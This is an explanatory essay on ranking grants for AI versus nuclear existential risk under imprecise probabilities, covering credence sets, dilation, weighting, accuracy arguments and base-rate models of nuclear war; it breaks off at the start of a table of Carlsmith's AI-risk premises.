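# Ranking AI and nuclear catastrophe with imprecise probabilities: incomparability and cluelessness

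## What it means to rank AI risk against nuclear risk

Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons could each, on some accounts, end human civilisation, and funders have to decide how much to spend on reducing each risk. Suppose a donor can give one grant, either to researchers trying to keep advanced AI systems under human control or to an organisation trying to prevent nuclear war, and wants to do the most good. To rank the two grants, the donor needs to know, among other things, how likely each catastrophe is, but nobody has a well-supported number for either. The donor could calculate with a best guess, or use a whole set of probabilities and see which conclusions hold for all of them. The second method is more cautious, but it may not rank either grant above the other.

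### Calculating with one exact number

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A precise credence is a credence given by one exact number, which people often call a best guess. With precise credences the donor can work out the expected value of each grant: take every possible outcome, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014),

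E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω)

where ω runs over the ways the world could be, p(ω) is the credence in each of them, and f(ω) is the value that option f would have there. Change the credences p and the expected value changes too.

This donor cares most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A collapse of civilisation from which people never recover would count, but most catastrophes would not, and published estimates often concern smaller events. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked specialists about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as at least 10 million deaths, or about one person in 800. The experts' median answer was 5%, according to a Harvard Kennedy School seminar notice. Comparing that 5% with somebody's 3% for human extinction from AI would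 not show that nuclear war is the bigger existential risk.

Now the calculation, with invented figures. Suppose the donor's credence in an existential catastrophe this century is 2% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war. The AI grant would remove one millionth of the AI risk, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 × 0.000001, or 2 in 100 million. The nuclear grant would remove five millionths of the nuclear risk, perhaps because fewer people already work on the problem, and 0.005 × 0.000005 is 2.5 in 100 million. Count the loss as 8 billion lives, roughly everyone now alive. The AI grant then has an expected value of 160 lives and the nuclear grant 200. (Counting future generations would multiply both figures by the same amount and leave the order alone, provided the two catastrophes would destroy equally much.)

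The nuclear grant ranks higher. If the donor's credence in the AI catastrophe were 2.5%, the grants would tie at 200 expected lives each. At 2.6% the AI grant would rank higher, 208 to 200. Two finite numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other, so a donor with one exact probability for everything relevant always gets a ranking or a tie, however thin the evidence behind the probabilities. Defenders of single probabilities and defenders of sets disagree mainly about whether this is a virtue or a defect.

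### The bigger danger may not be the better grant

In the first version of the example, the AI risk was four times the nuclear risk, but the nuclear grant did more good. A donor needs to know both the size of each risk and what the money would change.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, give two separate reasons to estimate how likely nuclear war is. One is to decide how much attention it deserves next to other global risks, and the other is to find the policies that reduce it most. The likelihood alone doesn't determine which policies are best, and it can be hard to tell whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. For example, some nuclear-armed states keep their forces on high alert, ready to launch at short notice. This probably deters deliberate attacks, but it raises the chance of an accidental launch. Baum and colleagues point out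 that whether a campaign against high alert makes the world safer depends on which kind of war is more likely.

Forecasters have tried to judge policies as well as dangers. Williams and colleagues asked their 151 participants about six policies. According to the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, Williams reported that crisis-communication networks and fail-safe reviews (checks on the safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launch) scored highest for their potential to reduce the risk. A donor who has already chosen nuclear work could use these results directly. To compare a crisis hotline with a grant for AI research, the donor needs a common unit, which in the example was expected lives saved.

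Even then, the calculation only aids the decision. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) holds that information about risk "does not and cannot dictate decisions", since decisions also depend on preferences, attitudes to risk, and legal and budgetary limits.

### Where the probabilities come from

A real donor has to get the 2% and the 0.5% from somewhere, and the two dangers offer different material.

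Baum and colleagues sorted the ways nuclear war could start into 14 linked scenarios and compiled 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, the Second World War, and many crises and false alarms. They declined to calculate a probability. Doing so requires judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commanding officer, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov only helped to calm Savitsky down, and the submarine never came close to firing.

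So the nuclear record provides some evidence about the risk, but it doesn't determine a probability. The National Academies' committee concluded that there is little direct evidence on the probability of nuclear war, and that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on. It also found that scientists understand the immediate physical effects of the weapons much better than the effects on society or climate, including nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a large nuclear war. This gap matters because a nuclear war would have to do far more than destroy its targets to be an existential catastrophe, and no past event has tested whether one could.

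The donor has much less of a record to start from with AI. No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, so estimates rest mostly on arguments about what advanced systems will be able to do, whether people will manage to control them, and what would follow if people failed to do so. One method is to break the argument into steps, give each step a probability, and combine them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this and estimated a risk above 10%, but reviewers who used the same model reached different probabilities, according to the explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* Laying out the steps shows people where they disagree, but they still have to estimate the probability of each one.

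A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a rough comparison of the two cases. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from domain experts and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term geopolitical questions. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.4%. The summary *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. A shared historical record that pulls opinions together could explain this, but the evidence for that explanation is weak. The organisers measured the gap in percentage points, and two small probabilities can never be many points apart, even if one is a hundred times the other. AI has also changed a great deal since the forecasts were made.

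Other nuclear forecasts vary widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives the example of eight forecasters with excellent track records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying within the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million. The question is narrower than the donor's, since it covers one city and one month, but the spread shows that skilled people can reach very different numbers despite the long history of nuclear weapons.

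In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six on a fair die from general principles. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting how often similar houses burn. For a decision such as whether to expand a factory, there may be no sufficiently similar cases to count, so the probability is simply an estimate. Knight added that real cases differ by degrees and don't fall neatly into these three kinds. Neither of the donor's catastrophes has a record of similar cases like the one for house fires. Analysts can group and count some nuclear incidents, though only with a lot of judgment, so nuclear war is a little closer to the insurer's case than AI is.

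### Using a set of probabilities

Someone who thinks the evidence cannot support one number can use an imprecise credence, which is a range or set of numbers. People usually motivate this with examples like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems reasonable, it is hard to say what is wrong with 0.7497.

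The full version of this idea is the representor, the set of complete probability functions that together represent one person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry compares it to a committee. Each member assigns an exact probability to everything, including an AI catastrophe, a nuclear catastrophe, and a given grant achieving anything. The person has a definite view where all the members agree, and otherwise the person's view is the set of the members' answers.

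A representor contains more information than a list of credence ranges. For example, an urn might contain 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The credence that the next marble drawn is blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the credence that it is yellow. But each committee member's credences in blue and yellow must add up to exactly 2/3, and the two ranges alone don't include that constraint.

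The two grants' ranges can also overlap when everyone ranks the grants the same way. The organisers of the 2022 tournament found that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for nuclear risk. Suppose a committee has two members and the grants' effects are as before. One member puts the AI risk at 1% and the nuclear risk at 0.3%, which makes the AI grant worth 80 lives and the nuclear grant worth 120. The other puts the risks at 4% and 1%, which makes the grants worth 320 and 400 lives. Both members rank the nuclear grant first, but a donor who saw only the ranges, 80 to 320 for AI and 120 to 400 for nuclear, might give up on ranking the grants because the ranges overlap so much.

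### Four possible results

With one probability function there were three possible results, and a set of functions adds a fourth. Mogensen (2019) defines all four in *Maximal cluelessness*, a paper about a donor choosing between two charities. One option is better than another if its expected value is higher on every function in the representor, worse if it is lower on every function, and equal if the two values match on every function. The fourth result covers all remaining cases, where none of these relations holds. The table uses the same committee of two and changes only their credences.

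| The AI grant is… | Member 1: AI grant, nuclear grant | Member 2: AI grant, nuclear grant |
|---|---|---|
| better | 160, 120 | 320, 200 |
| worse | 80, 120 | 320, 400 |
| equal | 160, 160 | 320, 320 |
| incomparable | 80, 200 | 320, 200 |

*Expected lives saved, in invented figures.*

Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Incomparability is easy to confuse with a tie, since in both cases the donor prefers neither grant. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, explained that an indifferent person has determined that the options are equally preferable, while an undecided person has not.

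Mild sweetening, a small improvement to one option, breaks a tie between equal options but leaves incomparable options incomparable. If the nuclear grant becomes 1% more effective, its values in the "equal" row rise to 161.6 and 323.2, and it now ranks higher under both members. In the "incomparable" row, its value rises from 200 to 202, and the members still rank the options differently.

Under Mogensen's strict definitions, the AI and nuclear grants are incomparable if 99 members of a committee favour the AI grant and one favours the nuclear grant or considers them tied. Whether the grants are comparable therefore depends heavily on who is on the committee. If they are incomparable, the donor still needs a separate decision rule to determine which grant they may choose.

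### Origins

The ideas come from economics, statistics and moral philosophy, and were combined only recently. In 1921, Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, and later writers often cite that distinction as a reason to give up exact probabilities. But Knight himself wrote that the difference has no effect on conduct in a single isolated decision, because people treat their estimate like any other probability. The same year, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size at all. Levi (1974), in *On indeterminate probabilities*, began a long defence of sets of probabilities, and later argued that declining to give a number can be a clear-headed judgment about the evidence rather than a sign of confusion. The statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise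 Probabilities* gave the field its most complete theory and did much to popularise its name, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* explains. In moral philosophy, Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, argued that people are ignorant of most consequences of their actions, and so have little basis for choosing between them by their consequences. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, found Lenman's examples less troubling than he did, but identified a harder class of cases, including charitable giving, and suggested that sets of probabilities might describe the predicament, and Mogensen built on both papers.

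### The order of the steps

The donor's comparison has a natural order, because each step depends on the one before. The donor first decides whether to use one probability or a set of them and, if a set, how wide it should be for nuclear war and for AI. The donor then estimates how much each grant would change the risk and what that change is worth, and applies a decision rule to the results. If the grants are incomparable under that rule, the donor has to work out which choices are permissible, both for a single grant and for a series of grants over the years. All of these steps can be done while counting only effects that people can more or less foresee. The donor then considers long-run effects and, after those, consequences nobody has thought of. Either may undo a ranking that had looked secure, in which case the donor still has a grant to give and needs another way to choose.

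## Choosing between one probability and a set of probabilities

Before estimating either risk, the donor has to decide whether the evidence justifies a single probability or a set of probabilities. Philosophers have debated this mostly using examples of coins and urns, where the difference between good and poor evidence is easy to see.

People find it hard to put exact numbers on their beliefs. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, takes two explanations of this from Levi. A credence might be like the mass of a marble, which is exact even if the scales are poor. On this view, a donor who wavers between 1% and 3% for the probability of an AI catastrophe should think harder to reach a better estimate. Or a credence might be like the mass of a cloud, which has no exact boundary, so even perfect instruments would not find a single figure. Defenders of sets of probabilities hold that some evidence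 should leave even an ideally careful person without an exact credence. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, defends the opposing view that an exact credence is always permissible.

### Two coins, one number

Suppose you know that one coin is fair. All you know about a second coin, an example from Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017), is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. If you have to give one number for heads, you will probably say 0.5 for both. You have strong evidence for 0.5 for the fair coin, but you chose it for the second coin only because you had no reason to favour either side. The philosopher James M. Joyce, a leading defender of using sets of probabilities, thinks a single number leaves out this difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguishes the balance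 of evidence, meaning how far it favours one answer, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. The number 0.5 reflects the balance for both coins but omits the weight.

With a set of probabilities, you can distinguish the two beliefs, since your credence in heads is exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0.05 to 0.95 for the mystery coin. The Encyclopedia's entry also measures how far evidence about a claim is lacking, by subtracting from 1 both the lowest credence in the claim and the lowest credence in its opposite. This gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the fair coin and 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the mystery coin. Anyone with a single probability function always gets 0, even on subjects they know nothing about.

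Joyce also complains that a single probability commits you to far more than your evidence can support. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and you reach a probability of 0.5 for heads by spreading your credence evenly over every possible bias. You must then think that in 100 tosses every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. So you should prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to a $100 bet on the die landing on one. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about such a coin to justify that preference.

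An even spread also isn't fully neutral, because the probabilities depend on which quantity you spread your credence over. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) repeats Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 in length. If you spread your credence evenly over the lengths, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than 1/2 is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over the area of a face, the probability is 1/4, and over the volume, 1/8. The donor would have the same problem in estimating when a dangerous AI system will arrive. Computing power grows exponentially, so an even spread over amounts of computing puts most of the probability in the last few years of the period, while an even spread over years gives each year the same probability.

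### What an exact credence leaves open

Carr thinks these arguments rest on confusing a credence with an opinion about the coin. A person can have a credence of 0.5 in heads and still believe that the coin is probably biased, with no idea which way. The number describes how far the person is ready to rely on heads in reasoning and acting, and having an exact number is no more presumptuous than having an exact blood pressure. If Joyce asks whether your evidence justifies choosing the bet on the coin over the bet on the die, you can say that you aren't sure and still choose by your credence.

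A single probability function also reflects the weight of evidence, because it determines how your credence would change as you learn more. If you spread your credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin and then see three heads in a row, your credence that the next toss will land heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If you know the coin is fair, it stays at 0.5. Philosophers call a credence's stability under new evidence its resilience.

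The Encyclopedia's entry objects that resilience cannot explain why someone would rather bet on the fair coin. The urn described earlier holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If someone maximises expected value and has credences r, b and y in the three colours, the first preference implies that r > b. The second implies that b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No single probability function fits both preferences, but someone with a set of functions can explain them as a dislike of unknown odds.

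This supports sets only if the preferences are reasonable. Some experiments have found these preferences rarer than people had thought, and one rival explanation is that people habitually suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage. A donor who cares only about lives saved would need a further reason to favour the grant with the better-known odds.

### Whether exact credences need known chances

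The philosopher Roger White's candidate for a principle that could require imprecise credences is the chance grounding thesis. It allows an exact credence only to someone who knows the objective chance. Everyone else must have a credence that covers every chance their evidence leaves open. Carr points out that people almost never know objective chances, so nearly all uncertain credences would run from 0 to 1. The donor's credences in both catastrophes would span roughly that range too, so the donor could not compare them. The thesis is too strict, because people can reasonably be more confident of some things than others without knowing any chances.

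Joyce does not seem to accept the thesis in this form. Suppose you draw a coin at random from an urn containing 50 coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 50 with a 0.25 chance. The thesis would require a credence in heads that covers both chances, but the right credence is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. A defender of sets can therefore allow some exact credences even when the coin's own chance is unknown. This doesn't help the donor much, because the 0.5 depends on knowing the proportions in the urn, and the actual world was not drawn from a collection of possible worlds in known proportions.

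Very wide sets also make it hard to learn. Suppose each member of the committee starts with a credence t in heads and treats that opinion as worth s tosses. After n tosses with k heads, the member's credence is

(st + k) / (s + n)

Suppose every committee member has s = 2, and their values of t cover the whole range from 0 to 1. After 8 tosses with 6 heads, the committee's range is 0.6–0.8, and after 98 tosses with 60 heads it is 0.60–0.62. But if the committee also includes members with arbitrarily large values of s, the tosses will hardly change some members' opinions, and the range stays at 0 to 1. Lyon accepts that sets narrow as they should only under certain assumptions, which he considers plausible in real life. For the range to narrow here, the donor must exclude members with s above some limit before seeing any evidence. For a catastrophe that has never happened, n is close to 0,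 so the range depends almost entirely on which members the donor included.

### A coin toss that widens a credence

White's best-known objection is a puzzle. Suppose you have no idea whether the Andromeda galaxy contains intelligent life, so your credence covers everything from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "life" showing.

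Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if there is life in Andromeda, because the heads side carries the true answer. Your credence in heads must therefore match your credence in life, which still runs from 0 to 1 because the toss gave you no information about Andromeda. The same thing happens if "no life" shows. The table shows how the toss affects three committee members' credences.

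| Member's credence in life | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "life" shows | Heads, if "no life" shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

This widening, which happens whatever the result, is called dilation. White thinks it shows that something is wrong with using sets of probabilities. You know beforehand that your credence in heads will spread over the whole range, and if you know what you will reasonably believe after learning more, you should arguably believe it already. But nobody should have a credence of 0 to 1 that a fair coin will land heads before it lands. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 in life does not have this problem.

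Defenders of sets can reply that each row is coherent. Every member thinks the two results equally likely, and the average of the member's two later credences is 0.5, the same as its earlier credence. The later credences differ between rows because the friend's writing has tied the coin to a question on which the members disagree. Once you see the result, "did it land heads?" is exactly as hard as "is there life in Andromeda?" This explains the widening well enough, but the practical worry remains that a person with a set may do better to refuse free evidence. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2010) makes a related argument, that such a person may pass up a series of bets with a guaranteed profit.

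### Where the edges come from

Defenders of sets reject exact credences because they think picking one number among many equally good ones is arbitrary. Carr argues that sets have the same problem. In an example of Elga's, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Any exact number looks arbitrary. But if the defender of sets answers "0.2 to 0.8", it is hard to see why the evidence would require that range rather than 0.2 to 0.80001. Walley more or less conceded the point for sets that are meant to describe someone's beliefs completely.

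Calling both ranges permissible does not favor ranges over exact probabilities, since a defender of exact probabilities can also call both 0.44 and 0.45 permissible. Using the full range from 0 to 1 instead brings back the problem with chance grounding.

A better answer is that an interval's ends are vague. Lyon treats an interval as an imperfect model of a vague credence, and quotes the philosopher David Christensen's analogy with Lake Champlain. The lake has no exact northern or southern end, but a map-maker who gives two latitudes for its ends still describes it far better than one who gives a single latitude in the middle. Lyon also proposes a finer model in which each probability belongs to the set to some degree. He represents his credence that it will rain today as a smooth curve that peaks at 0.8, with no sudden cutoff in membership. He admits that he could have chosen a slightly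 different curve. DiGiovanni similarly argues that an interval with somewhat arbitrary ends is still less arbitrary than one number.

We can use the two grants to test whether a range is less arbitrary than a single probability in a way that matters. In the earlier example, the AI grant was worth 80 lives for each percentage point of AI risk and tied with the nuclear grant at 2.5%, so moving a best guess from 2.4% to 2.6% reverses the ranking. If the donor instead uses a range of 1% to 4%, moving the top to 3.9% or 4.1% makes no difference. A small change to either end of the range matters only near the tie. With a range of 1% to 2.4% the nuclear grant is better, and with 1% to 2.6% the grants are incomparable. Such a change can remove a ranking but cannot reverse it. This is a real advantage for a donor who mainly fears backing the wrong grant with false confidence, but it does little for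 one who just needs an answer.

### Putting weights on the set

If some probabilities in the range are more plausible than others, the donor could give them more weight. Carr thinks this is the natural way to model vague edges, and that it ends the case for sets. Give each function cᵢ in the representor a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and average them:

c*(X) = Σ wᵢ cᵢ(X)

The result, c*, is a single probability function, and a grant's expected value under c* is the same weighted average of its expected values under the members of the set. Carr argues that the weights are the donor's credences about which function the evidence supports, so the donor has ordinary exact credences and some uncertainty about whether they are the right ones.

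In the earlier "incomparable" case, both committee members valued the nuclear grant at 200 lives, while one valued the AI grant at 80 and the other at 320. Let w be the weight on the member who values AI more. The AI grant is then worth 80 + 240w lives, which exceeds 200 only when w is above 0.5. The nuclear grant therefore ranks higher at 0.49, and the AI grant at 0.51. A donor who could not say which member was right now has to say whether w is above or below 0.5. DiGiovanni objects that if the donor had no good reason to pick one probability, there will often be no good reason to pick one weighting.

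Giving equal weight to every part of a probability range doesn't settle the ranking, because there is more than one way to make the weights equal. Suppose the donor's range for the AI risk is 0.1% to 10%. Spreading the weight evenly over the percentages gives an average of 5.05%, so the AI grant saves an expected 404 lives, compared with 200 for the alternative. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.1%–1% counts as much as 1%–10%, gives an average of about 2.15%, and the AI grant saves only 172.

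The donor could also go by intuition, since most people would name some number if forced to. DiGiovanni grants this, but replies that a number given under pressure may not be what you believe, and that intuitions about unfamiliar subjects can be systematically wrong. Carr's position is more modest than this reply assumes. Carr says the position shouldn't try to identify the correct credence, because poor evidence calls for uncertainty about which credence is rational. So the donor may use 2.4% or 2.6% without false certainty, but the position doesn't help in choosing between them.

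Lyon insists that his degrees of membership are not probabilities, which would keep the set from reducing to a single probability function. But the donor still has to use the degrees to compare options. Averaging the functions, weighted by degree, produces Carr's single function. Counting only the functions above some minimum degree gives the set a sharp boundary again. Some graded rules for comparing options avoid both results.

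### Accuracy

Another argument for exact numbers starts from the idea that beliefs should be as close to the truth as possible. On one measure of closeness, a credence p that a coin will land heads scores 1 − (1 − p)² if it lands heads and 1 − p² if it lands tails. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.75 either way. Schoenfield gives a proof about how a range such as 0.05 to 0.95 could score.

Suppose the range scores 0.64 on heads. Exact credences can earn every score from 0 to 1, so one of them also scores 0.64 on heads. Here it is 0.4, which scores 0.84 on tails. If the range scored more than 0.84 on tails, it would never be less accurate than 0.4 and would sometimes be more accurate, so nobody should ever have a credence of 0.4. If it scored less than 0.84, nobody should ever have the range. Defenders of sets cannot accept either result, because they think each belief is the right response to some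 evidence. The range must therefore score exactly 0.84 on tails, the same as 0.4. Some exact credence will match the range on any acceptable numerical score, so a concern for accuracy can never require the range. Schoenfield gives a similar proof for scores that are not numbers.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that Joyce cannot both defend imprecise credences and hold that credences are rational because of their closeness to the truth. They use a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which shows that no scoring rule for imprecise credences is strictly proper. A scoring rule is strictly proper if people always get the best expected score by reporting exactly the credence they have, as they do under the rule above.

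He could keep sets by giving up the idea that accuracy is all that matters. Schoenfield's conclusion allows for this, since it says that if some evidence does require a range, rationality requires something besides accuracy. Her proof also shows only that the exact credence ties with the range. She points out that the same reasoning, run in reverse, would stop accuracy from requiring a credence of 0.5 even for a coin you know to be fair. She takes this as a reason not to permit ranges at all, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that accuracy scores capture everything about how well a belief fits the evidence. She doesn't insist on exact numbers everywhere, and suggests that for a complicated question, such as who will win an election, it may be indeterminate what a person's credence is or should be.

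Good forecasters give exact probabilities on murky geopolitical questions and do much better than chance, so exact numbers must contain some information. DiGiovanni accepts this, but replies that people with imprecise credences aren't guessing at random either, and that nobody has a record of forecasting the distant future. The forecasting record may justify two decimal places, but he knows of no evidence that it justifies arbitrarily many. In the example, the choice of grant depended on the difference between 0.024 and 0.026, which is in the third decimal place.

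### Nuclear war and AI

The donor can start by checking whether the choice between one probability and a set matters. In the example, the AI grant is better either way if every credible estimate of the AI risk is above 5%. The choice matters when the credible estimates fall on both sides of 2.5%.

A single probability is easy to defend for some questions about nuclear war. Analysts can count past false alarms, so a credence about the chance of another one in the next decade is fairly resilient, and forecasters have a track record on similar questions. A set of probabilities for that chance would be narrow enough to make little difference. The case for a set is stronger for the chance that a false alarm leads to war, because experts interpret the same incidents differently. It is stronger still for the chance that a war leads to extinction, for which there is no record.

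Much of the evidence about AI consists of conflicting arguments, and sometimes even the direction of an effect is in doubt. DiGiovanni's example is work towards a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety researchers and governments time to prepare, but it could also come too early to be useful, or restrain careful developers while careless ones catch up. Someone might think about this for a long time and conclude neither that one side is stronger nor that the two are equally strong. If an open letter calling for a pause went from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, that would be slightly more evidence in favour, but it wouldn't settle the question. DiGiovanni offers the case as an illustration and is not confident that even this one requires a set of probabilities. A donor persuaded by Carr would choose a single probability, expect to revise it a good deal, and fund accordingly in the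 meantime.

Using an exact probability for nuclear war and a set of probabilities for AI may not produce a ranking. In the "incomparable" case, both committee members gave the nuclear grant the same value, but their disagreement about AI still prevented a ranking. A donor who uses a set for either danger therefore has to work out its range and whether that range extends past the point where the grants tie.

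## Setting the ranges for nuclear war and for AI

To set a range for nuclear war, the donor can start with the fact that no two states have fired nuclear weapons at each other in the 81 years the weapons have existed. The range for AI has to come from arguments and other people's forecasts.

### Counting the peaceful years

The formula that narrowed the committee's range for a coin, (st + k) / (s + n), belongs to Walley's imprecise beta model, which Walley (2002) took up again in work on the foundations of statistics. To apply it to nuclear war, treat each year as a toss that comes up either "exchange" or "no exchange". Then n is 81 and k is 0. Here t is a member's initial opinion about the yearly chance of an exchange, and s is measured in years. With s = 2, a member's credence in an exchange next year is

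(2t + 0) / (2 + 81) = 2t/83

The values of t run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the credences run from about 0 to 2/83, or 2.4%.

The donor also wants a figure for the rest of the century. Compounding 2.4% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 gives 84%, which is too high, because it assumes that the member learns nothing from further years of peace. For the member at the top of the range, the chance of no exchange is 81/83 in the first year, 82/84 in the second if the first was peaceful, and so on up to 154/156 in 2100. Most of the product cancels:

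81/83 × 82/84 × … × 154/156 = (81 × 82) / (155 × 156) ≈ 0.27

The chance of at least one exchange by 2100 therefore ranges from about 0 to about 73% (1 − 0.27).

The ranges also depend on the choice of s. The documentation of a statistics package on R-universe includes a 1996 example of Walley's in which one of six draws from a bag is a red marble. The 95% interval for the share of red marbles is 0.3% to 66% with s = 2 and 0.8% to 58% with s = 1. For nuclear war, s = 1 lowers the top of the yearly range to 1.2% and the top of the range for 2100 to 48%.

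The donor also has to decide what to count. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed too few people to meet the tournament's definition. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and one team noted that such choices can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. If the donor counts 1945 as one year of nuclear use in 82, the yearly range becomes 1.2% to 3.6%, and the range for 2100 becomes 47% to 85%, with the lower end up from 0. There is a case for leaving 1945 out, though, because the Carnegie Endowment's researchers doubt that we can learn much about today from it, partly because Japan didn't know that the bomb existed and so the threat of it could not have forced a surrender.

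The model also treats every year as an identical trial, but 2026 was an unusual year for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement, and negotiations had not begun by December. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The association notes that a formal dialogue among their three countries, Britain and France has produced no tangible results on arms control since it began in 2010.

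In a 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, specialists who were more worried about a nuclear catastrophe often mentioned the weakening of arms control agreements, but the median respondent would not have changed their forecast because of a summit between adversaries. This suggests that the end of the treaty is a reason to raise the top of the range, and that the Shenzhen meeting is hardly a reason to lower it. To raise the top in the model, the donor could give past years less weight. Treating the 81 years as worth only 40 doubles the top of the yearly range to 4.8% and raises the top for 2100 to 87%.

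More peaceful years cannot raise the bottom of the range. A member who started with t close to 0 still has a credence close to 0, which makes a nuclear grant worth almost nothing to them. To exclude such members, the donor needs evidence that the count leaves out, such as expert opinion or the crises and false alarms that Baum and colleagues compiled. Williams and colleagues converted older surveys of experts into yearly rates. A 1997 survey implied 0.68% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat, and a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar implied 2.2% for a nuclear attack, although the ten years it asked about passed without one. If the donor concludes from the near misses that any yearly credence below 0.15% is unreasonable, the range for 2100 is roughly 10% to 73%.

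### From a first exchange to extinction

The table lists the steps from a nuclear exchange to an existential catastrophe. Each range is conditional on the steps above it having happened. Every figure except the 73% is invented for illustration.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one exchange by 2100 | 10% | 73% | 7 |
| The exchange escalates to a large-scale war | 5% | 50% | 10 |
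| Smoke cools the climate enough to ruin harvests worldwide | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Civilisation collapses | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Humanity dies out or never recovers | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| All five | 0.00005% | 2.2% | 44,000 |

The historical record provides evidence only for the first row. Even if the donor learned the exact chance of an exchange, the top of the final range would still be 6,000 times the bottom.

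The best evidence on escalation probably comes from three workshops the Carnegie Endowment held in 2024, in which 36 specialists and forecasters considered imaginary crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would pass from each threshold to the next, starting with 100 more deaths and a nuclear alert and ending with a nuclear attack on an American state. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied a reasonable prospect of controlling a war after the first nuclear use. But for one crisis with China, estimates of the chance of an all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude, from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 10^21.

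Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, and others doubted that a global war would. On extinction, several pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live in places nobody would target, such as isolated Pacific islands. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 0.074% that they would cause extinction, which suggests about a 2% chance of the second given the first. The experts' medians, 8% and 0.55%, suggest about 7%. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, since different people may have given the two.)

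### A chain of premises for AI

Carlsmith's argument about AI has the same form. It concerns systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand how to gain power. Hadshar's account of the tournament's AI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four premises. His original total was 5% by 2070, which he later raised to above 10%. The last row before the total is the combined probability of the remaining steps, implied by the 5% total. The ranges are again invented, and cover the period to 2100.

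| Premise | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Donor's range, by 2100 |
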